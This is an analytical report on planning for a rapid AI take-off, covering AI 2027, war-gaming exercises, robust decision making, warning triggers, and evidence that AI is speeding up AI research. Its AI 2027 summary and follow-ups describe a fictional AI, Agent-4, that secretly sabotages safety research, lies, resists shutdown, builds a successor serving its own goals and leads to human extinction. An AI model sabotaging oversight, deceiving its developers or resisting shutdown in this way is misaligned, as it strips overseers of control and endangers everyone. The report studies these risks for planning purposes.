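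Continued growth also needs people to come up with new ideas, which get harder to find. Sytsma's economy without AI keeps growing at 1.8 per cent a year only because he assumes that the share of its people who work in research also grows by 1.8 per cent a year. Trustees who expected that economy to last until their worker retired would be assuming that this share will double.

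## Stories and exercises about the years before a singularity

Planners who want to include a singularity can write about the years before it. People still make the decisions in those years, and planners know something about how governments, companies and investors behave. Planners can end the detailed account near Vinge's horizon and describe only roughly what follows, such as whether anyone survives. Since 2025 they have tried this with detailed stories, which readers can check and dispute, and with exercises in which people act out a crisis.

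### A forecast written as a story

The best-known story is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is a sequel to a shorter scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in August 2021. The earlier scenario got many things wrong but foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on AI chip exports. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the project to produce the sequel. He wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and two other researchers, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

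The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, basing each on the one before, until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

*AI 2027* is not quite a scenario in the planners' sense, because the team was aiming for predictive accuracy and the story follows a single path until late 2027. But the team did not always pick the most likely event at each step. Lifland explained why in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include it. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63 per cent.

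### From coding assistants to a vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. The team tracks this with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company discovers in one week what would take its researchers a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the team thinks account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

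| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help researchers write code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Run experiments almost as well as the best engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Write code better, faster and more cheaply than any person | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the company's research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any person | 50 |

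In the scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by September a Chinese company is only two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging their work. A whistleblower leaks their memo about this to a newspaper. In October a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

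In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down, then return to systems whose reasoning they can read. They still reach superintelligence by April 2028, but people stay in control of it.

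If two committee members changed their votes, an extinction scenario would become something close to a benign singularity. This is useful to a planner, who can ask what might change a vote. The members who want to continue argue that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and that a pause would give China the lead. Better tests would weaken the first argument, and a treaty or a longer lead would weaken the second.

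The team wrote the extinction ending first, because it seemed more plausible, and found the hopeful one harder. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to write a version in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not think of politics that seemed realistic. This could just mean that a small team ran out of ideas. But a government could start working now on how it would get an extra year to make AI safe if it needed one.

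### Where the story becomes vague

The team says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where it could mostly extend existing trends. It thinks the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. By the time the forecast reaches October 2027, the team is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best people in most fields.

The story continues past that point anyway, because the AI Futures Project thought that simply asserting that a superintelligence would find a way to win would waste much of the work's value. But it covers 2027 month by month, and 2029 and 2030 in one chapter each. The hopeful ending leaves open who rules afterwards. The committee might hand control of the AI systems to elected bodies, or keep it and end democracy.

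To understand why the vote matters, a planner needs to know only that people die in one ending and survive in the other, possibly under a small group of rulers. She can ignore most of the later detail, such as the factories that cover the prairies and the rings of satellites around the sun by 2035.

The trustees can't influence the vote, so they would find the earlier chapters more useful. In those chapters, for example, share prices rise by 30 per cent in 2026 while junior programmers struggle to find work. This combination would strain a pension fund in the same way as the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

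### How the first predictions turned out

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) rated the pace of progress on each measure, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Overall, the pace was about 0.65.

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
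| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best coding score was 72 per cent when the story came out, and it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. The team also measured the length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the team's model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

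The 0.65 depends on how the team averaged the predictions. Weighting every prediction equally gives 0.75, but 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the team averaged the categories instead.

AI's help with research also fell behind schedule, mainly because the starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project says it made that estimate before METR published a trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools.

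A planner can use the overall figure of 0.65 to move the story's dates. In the story, the take-off runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, so the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and after allowing for this it estimates mid-2028 to mid-2030.

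All this tests the easiest part of the story, because the predictions for 2025 mostly extended trends, whereas the take-off depends on AI speeding up its own development. Everything after the vote also depends on the AI's goals. As a reader noted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, nobody can yet score whether a system has the goals its makers intended the way they can score a coding test.

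The narrow lead is the most important result for the plot. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain could slow down partly because its American rivals were well behind and the government then gave OpenBrain most of their computers. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) retells the story with two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain and an Agent-4 that resists being shut down.

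The team's forecasts have moved too. At publication, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2028. In the interview, released in August 2026 but held earlier that year, Lifland said that Kokotajlo now put this date at about 2030 but still saw a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland's own date was about 2035, and he said recent progress might bring these dates forward a little.

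### The curve behind the date

The team's model of when AI will automate coding starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. From 2024, that length doubled about every four months. The team gave substantial weight to the possibility that the doublings would speed up.

Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings, in months, is

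4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40

If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles in the next four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI could complete tasks of any length after 40 months. That date is the same whether AI can handle one-minute or one-hour tasks today. If every doubling took four months, AI could by then complete tasks only 1,024 times longer than it can today. A small assumption about acceleration, which past data can barely test, therefore has an enormous effect on the date.

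The assumption has some basis. Someone who can finish a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills than the early ones. But that argument gives no estimate of how much faster each doubling should be.

The most thorough critique of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a computational physicist who went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code and objected to the accelerating curve, among many other things. The team released a revised model in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees about the curve, and its author had already set the chance of acceleration to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanks titotal for the critique but argues that in several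 places it demands too close a fit to past data.

Lifland accepted some of the objections and changed the model. By July 2025 the team had pushed back its middle estimate for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. But he rejected the argument that forecasts of this kind aren't worth making.

The critics have the better case on the date, but the story depends less on the model than one might expect. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts published with it mostly explained the team's reasoning about dates it had already chosen, because moving the take-off by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. A committee could face the same vote in 2033, but by then it might have better tests, a treaty or different rivals. A planner who moves the date should therefore also check whether the vote would still be as close.

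The title of AI 2027 made the team's uncertainty about timing harder to see. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its members thought AGI was more likely than not to come later. Lifland said that many readers focused on the year more than the team had expected.

### Finding where people disagree

Defenders of *AI 2027* say it helps people find exactly where they disagree. The team asked critics to write their own version, starting from the first point where they thought the story went wrong, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes.

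One critic might object to the events of March 2027 because she doubts that AI can take over coding so soon. Another might accept everything until September but expect companies to have little trouble giving AI the right goals. Watching AI do programming work can settle the first objection, but settling the second requires research on how training shapes an AI system's behaviour.

Writing the story also forced the team to be specific about Agent-4's goals. The team had to list the goals such a system might have and then choose among them. Lifland recalled giving the chosen goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Detailed stories are always improbable, so the low figure is not an objection in itself, but it does show how little anyone knows about the goals such a system would have, and the story's ending depends on those goals.

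This has worked only partly. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's response, predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027, which anyone will be able to check. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative stories people wrote, given how many had read the original.

A single story can also narrow people's thinking. The transport experts who worked with only one scenario tended to move towards the investments that suited it. The second ending of *AI 2027* doesn't solve this, because the take-off starts in 2027 in both endings. A department that used it should therefore add a scenario in which AI progress slows.

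### Two moonshots

Exercises require participants to make the hard choices a government would face, whereas people reading a story can agree that a choice is hard without having to make it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise from RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Each one presents an immediate crisis that is also a sign of much larger changes to come.

Participants play senior American officials in a meeting led by a pretend National Security Advisor. Their staffs present options, and they decide what to recommend to the president. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, they first learn from intelligence reports that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American AI company then says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

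Participants immediately had trouble deciding what to believe. They had to assess for themselves the technical judgments behind China's timetable and the company's claim. They also disagreed about what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Participants' recommendations for dealing with China depended on what they feared most. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI work or hinder China's, while those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government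 procedures.

A planner can learn more from why the participants disagreed than from how many chose each option. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether being first would bring a durable advantage, and to develop its own understanding of advanced AI at home and abroad. Participants also wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies to be in place before the technology became more powerful. These recommendations would be sensible even if AGI were twenty years away.

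### Rivals around a table

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, gives more weight to competition. Players act as AI companies and governments, choose which technologies and policies to pursue, and react to one another's moves over several imagined years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games, finds that races between developers were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal.

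A game's designers decide which technologies players can develop and how dangerous those technologies are. If AI causes a catastrophe in most games, that partly reflects the rules, so the frequency is not an estimate of the real probability. The players' behaviour is more informative, especially when they break agreements they had good reasons to keep, but people take risks in a game that they might not take with a real country.

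### The Ottawa workshop

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a more conventional exercise. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry spent a day in Ottawa discussing scenarios for 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. The scenarios were built from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

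| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI barely improves | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, but short of AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between their owners | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
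| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure it serves everyone |
| Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, whereas in 2023 the British office still kept it among the wild cards. The Canadian hosts chose scenarios to reveal neglected dangers, and they described superintelligence by who controls it, so they didn't have to explain how such a mind would think. The trustees could do the same and ask what would happen to pensions if superintelligence were controlled by rival governments, by a single ruler or by no human.

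Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should prepare for the whole range of scenarios, including superintelligence within five years. They recommend that no one develop AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. If the United States and China are unwilling to cooperate, other countries should prepare agreements that the two could join later. A country like Canada could begin that work without waiting for either.

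A day's discussion can't show that any of this would succeed. The three superintelligence scenarios all lead to a call for international cooperation, but of different kinds. Rivals trying to avoid a war would need limits on the military use of AI, while preventing an uncontrollable superintelligence would require controls on developing it. Officials would have to work out the details of these limits and controls before they could test a treaty.

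### What an exercise can test

The trustees could run an exercise in an afternoon. Suppose younger members contribute $40 million of the $100 million the fund receives each year, and they stop paying after frightening news about AI. Pensions still cost $90 million a year, so the fund has to sell $30 million of its investments each year. The trustees might discover that only one committee can approve the sales and that it doesn't meet for another ten weeks.

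An exercise can reveal missing information, slow procedures and confusion about who is in charge. The trustees would need to fix such problems whatever made the members stop paying. But the organisers have to make up when a take-off happens and how a superintelligence behaves, so the exercise can't reveal either. Similarly, if most of the trustees sold AI shares during the exercise, they would have learned nothing about whether AI shares were going to fall.

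Exercises don't necessarily predict what leaders would do either. A participant can recommend confronting China without facing voters, allies or the risk of a real war. The organisation can learn more by changing one detail and running the exercise again. If officials call for calm when the American company leads by a year but ask for emergency powers when it leads by a month, the length of the lead probably matters to them.

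### Do scenarios change what happens?

In February 2026, Citrini Research and Alap Shah published a 7,000-word essay describing how AI might damage the economy within two years. In their scenario, companies replace workers with AI so quickly that people can no longer afford what the companies sell. Share prices fall by 38 per cent and displaced workers default on their mortgages. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reported that the social media post launching the essay received 19 million views in a day.

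Investors paid attention, but the 38 per cent fall happens only in the scenario. Even if shares had dropped the next day, it would have been hard to separate the essay's effect from that of other news. Axios also questioned whether companies could shed workers so fast and whether the American government would do so little about it.

Still, if enough investors or pension members acted on a scenario like this, they could help bring about what it describes, as in Jedlička's social singularity. A story about two countries racing to build superintelligence could likewise persuade each government that the other had already started.

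The AI Futures Project says that it was emphatically not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy with *AI 2027*, and that it hopes the events in the story never happen. But one reader might still take the story as a reason to slow down, and another as a reason to beat China. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Most scenarios get less attention than that, though it doesn't show that he changed any policy.

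Its influence on other planners is easier to see. People who worked on it advised the Centre for Future Generations, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota list it among their examples of AI scenarios. So when several sets of scenarios include a similar take-off, their agreement is weaker evidence than if the planners had worked independently.

A scenario can also prevent what it describes, which makes it hard to evaluate. Suppose *AI 2027* had persuaded governments to restrict AI research, and no take-off had followed. The story would have been wrong about the date even if it had been right about what would happen without the restrictions. Planners therefore can't judge a warning by its accuracy alone, but they also can't assume it worked whenever the disaster doesn't happen.

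In July 2026 the team published a follow-up that openly recommends a course of action. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, in *AI 2040: Plan A* the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and each checks that the other complies, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Even with this delay, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. A pension fund that relied on contributions from wages would have very little coming in about five years before the singularity.

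## Testing plans against a rapid take-off and setting warning signs

Pension fund trustees who disagree about whether a rapid take-off is coming can still test their plan against one, along with many other futures. They can wait to judge how likely each future is until they know which ones would make the plan fail. They can also decide in advance how they will respond to trouble and which warning sign will trigger the response.

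### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

The RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the first of these methods, which planners now call robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). An analyst starts with a plan that somebody already favours, runs it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and looks for what the failures have in common. Then she amends the plan and runs it again. An analyst who maximises expected value instead starts with probabilities and works out which plan is best. A robust plan does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, though another plan might do better in any one of them.

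The trustees can try this on a small scale. Their fund receives $100 million a year in contributions and pays $90 million in pensions. Suppose some members stop paying in for a few years, and the trustees plan to cover the gap with $60 million of investments they can sell quickly. They test five sizes of loss and five durations, which makes 25 futures. The table shows how many millions of dollars the fund would need in each.

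| Contributions lost | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 per cent | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
| 60 per cent | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| 80 per cent | 70 | 140 | 210 | 280 | 350 |

The plan fails in 12 futures, all with a loss of at least 40 per cent. The table doesn't show why members stopped paying. They might have expected to be rich or dead before retirement, or lost their jobs to AI or an ordinary recession. Trustees can therefore accept the same table whether they expect a take-off or find the idea absurd.

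Next, the trustees look for amendments. They could double the reserve, or change the fund's rules so that it pays only 80 per cent of each pension while contributions are far below normal.

| Plan | Futures in which it fails, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| $60 million reserve | 12 |
| $120 million reserve | 8 |
| $60 million reserve and reduced pensions | 8 |
| $120 million reserve and reduced pensions | 5 |

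The trustees need to consider probability only at the last step. If investments that the fund can sell quickly earn two percentage points less than its others, holding the extra $60 million in them costs $1.2 million a year. Suppose that running out of money would cost members $100 million. The larger reserve is then worth having if the annual chance of a disruption that only it would cover is above 1.2 per cent. The trustees might all agree that the chance is above that level even if their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 per cent.

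The number of failures depends on which futures the trustees chose to test, so 12 failures out of 25 doesn't mean a 48 per cent chance of failing. If they had tested losses only up to 40 per cent, the first plan would have failed in only 3 futures out of 15.

Planners who study AI have many more factors to combine. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law in which Hua and Belfield's factors made 486 combinations. That was too many to assess by hand, so they mostly looked at one factor at a time, which can hide how the factors interact. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with 15,116,544 combinations, which would take about 29 years of nonstop work to review at one minute each. They instead surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the possibilities to four scenarios, which can be no more reliable than the experts' forecasts.

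A computer could test a plan against all 15 million combinations in a few hours if it had a formula for how the plan would turn out in each. The trustees have one because pension payments can be calculated with arithmetic. Nobody has a tested formula for how a treaty would affect an AI system with hidden goals. A planner could still write an untested one, but the failures the computer found would then depend on her guesses.

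### Plans that change when a warning comes

Lempert and his colleagues tested their method on a century of economic growth and pollution. Fixed policies failed in many futures, while the more robust ones changed as events unfolded. Planners call a policy that changes in this way an adaptive plan. It includes a response chosen in advance and a trigger, the observable level of an indicator at which the response begins.

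London's flood defences are a well-known example. The Environment Agency monitors the sea level and other indicators, and its plan for the Thames lists the works that different rises would require. Officials have to choose those works long before the water reaches a dangerous height. They expect to decide by about 2040 how to replace or improve the present barrier, so that the new defences are ready by 2070.

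The trustees' version could be much quicker. In their exercise, they waited ten weeks for a committee to approve the sale of investments. They could agree now that the fund's manager may sell up to $30 million without the committee's approval if contributions stay 10 per cent below normal for three months.

Choosing indicators is easier than choosing the thresholds for acting on them. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the normal course of a new technology. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is whether schools, labour markets and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. These are sensible things to watch, but he sets no threshold for most of them, so two officials could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to act.

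### RAND's advice on forecasts

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review how officials can use forecasts of AGI. Language models wrote most of the first draft of this RAND report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than treat them as dates to plan around. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan this way, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

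The RAND team sorts policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and ways to track trends would be useful whether it arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not. Officials who choose a policy that depends on timing should state the timing they assume and say when they will review that assumption.

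Different policies also need different warning signs. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because a system that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can follow changes in wages and employment. But unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to build, so a government that waited for job losses before starting them would have nothing ready to expand.

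Two triggers have been proposed for rethinking plans that assume AGI is far away. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The other is AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Neither trigger would start a response automatically. Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires". They point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated one benchmark after another, yet no single milestone has changed policy much. Experts disagree about what it means when AI reaches a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. That is a fair reason to let officials use their judgment, but the response would then start later than under an adaptive plan, because when a trigger was met, officials would first have to debate what to do.

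The report also concedes that watching and responding may fail. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and if they are right, many of the preparations "may not mature in time". Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize what they can finish quickly.

### How early a warning has to come

A trigger has to come before the danger by at least as long as the response takes. Suppose a government is worried about AI that can complete 80-hour tasks, about two weeks of full-time work and so close to RAND's first trigger. Its response, perhaps moving the most capable systems into more secure data centres, takes 12 months. Let H be the task length that worries the government, L the time the response takes, and D the time in which task length doubles. The response must start when task length reaches

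H × 2^(−L/D)

If D is 4 months, there are three doublings in a year, so the government has to start when the level reaches 10 hours. If D is 7 months, it can wait until the level reaches about 24 hours. The table gives the starting level for other responses.

| Time the response takes | Length doubles every 4 months | Length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 48 hours | 59 hours |
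| 6 months | 28 hours | 44 hours |
| 12 months | 10 hours | 24 hours |
| 24 months | 1.25 hours | 7.4 hours |

METR's measurements partly support both columns. Its early work found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while more recent estimates are nearer four months. Its January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that pace, the government would have to start a 12-month response when AI could complete tasks of less than 5 hours.

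AI has already passed the 10-hour level. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A government that expected doublings every four months and began its response in November 2026 would therefore finish about ten months after AI reached 80-hour tasks.

Nobody can say whether AI has reached a task length of 24 hours. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. If task length had doubled every seven months from February's 12 hours, it would have reached 24 in September. A government waiting for METR to report 24 hours might not get that report until METR writes longer tasks, even if AI has already reached that length.

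The measure is also easy to misread. Twelve hours is how long the tasks take a skilled person, not the AI, which may finish much sooner and succeeds only about half the time. At an 80 per cent success rate, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 1 hour and 10 minutes. If the government applied its 10-hour trigger at that rate, the model would still be about three doublings short, which is a year at the four-month pace.

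Task length is also weak evidence of whether AI can choose a good research question, work with other people or cope with a disorganized workplace, and it is no evidence of the AI's goals. A planner can use it as a rough sign of how much work AI could take over, but two systems with the same score could pose very different dangers.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

RAND's second trigger depends on events inside AI companies, and much of the evidence comes from one of them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches RAND's 50 per cent in February 2027, but two points are a poor basis for a forecast. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and leading work under supervision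 is less than automating it. At the time, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

METR reached a less reassuring conclusion in November, after an 11-week study that used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The evidence includes unreleased models that are better than any the public has used.

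METR was confident that the extra speed did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

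Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave a government relying on the judgment of METR's researchers.

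The acceleration also suggests that progress was closer to the schedule in *AI 2027* in 2026 than in 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the pace several months ahead of the story, but a rough conversion suggests it is about on time. If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it raised overall progress by about 72 per cent. The story attributes half of progress to better algorithms, so that half would have to run about 2.4 times as fast, which is between the story's multipliers of 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027. This conversion assumes that scores on a capability index measure the same thing as the story's multiplier.

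### Why staff reports and lines of code can mislead

Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. If they were right, most of the gain did not lead to faster progress in the models, which were improving only about twice as fast. Faster researchers may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

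Staff reports of how much AI helps them may also be wrong. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample and the way its questions were framed. In METR's own trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

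Code output can be counted without asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But their research output may have grown by less. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and half thinking, and every experiment needs the same amount of each. If AI wrote all her code instantly, she could do twice as much thinking and run twice as many experiments, which would need only twice as much code.

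An eightfold increase therefore means something else has changed. AI might be doing some of the thinking, or engineers might be writing code they once wouldn't have bothered to write. Kwa, who works at METR, has tried to infer the gain in research from the gain in code, but he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One reply is that when code is easier to produce, people can test more ideas, but the ideas themselves don't improve.

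### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A singularity of the kind Good described requires each improvement to help produce a larger one. A company could double its pace once and then stay at the new speed without meeting this condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong this feedback would have to be. The lead author works at METR, but the paper came out in September, before METR's findings.

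They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers, more chips or any other added input. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms improve models, and better models add to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × c × e > 1

Here r is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1 per cent more research effort. The second term, c, is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when algorithms improve, measured on a logarithmic scale. The last term, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher.

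Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5. The condition then holds if e is above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

They have almost no direct evidence for e, so they make a generous guess. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from AI. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, because

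4^(1/16) = 1.09

This is below 15 per cent, so they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, although it seemed to be strengthening.

The conclusion depends heavily on r. In one estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than algorithms are improving, r is below 1 and the required gain is higher.

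The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate from METR's newer evidence, in which Anthropic's staff said their productivity had doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If research productivity had really doubled, the gain would be above 15 per cent a point as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But Cunningham and colleagues think such self-reports are probably too high, and speeding up individual tasks speeds up research as a whole by less.

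Even a loop that is strong enough today may weaken. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that stage use almost no computing power, training would become nearly twice as efficient and then stop improving until someone improved the other stage. Companies could also run short of data or of computers for experiments. Local opposition is already a constraint, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

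Some evidence does support a rapid take-off. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. If AI is improving at judgment as well as at coding, one of the likelier bottlenecks is easing.

Progress could also accelerate mainly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in everything at once. The trustees might then read about frequent mathematical breakthroughs while hospitals and pension funds changed slowly.

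### A trigger that people are already disputing

Anthropic has set itself something close to an adaptive plan. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its own set of safety rules, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version, under which Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its AI development.

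In August Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached this line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thought Anthropic had already met it. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised the company's analysis within weeks.

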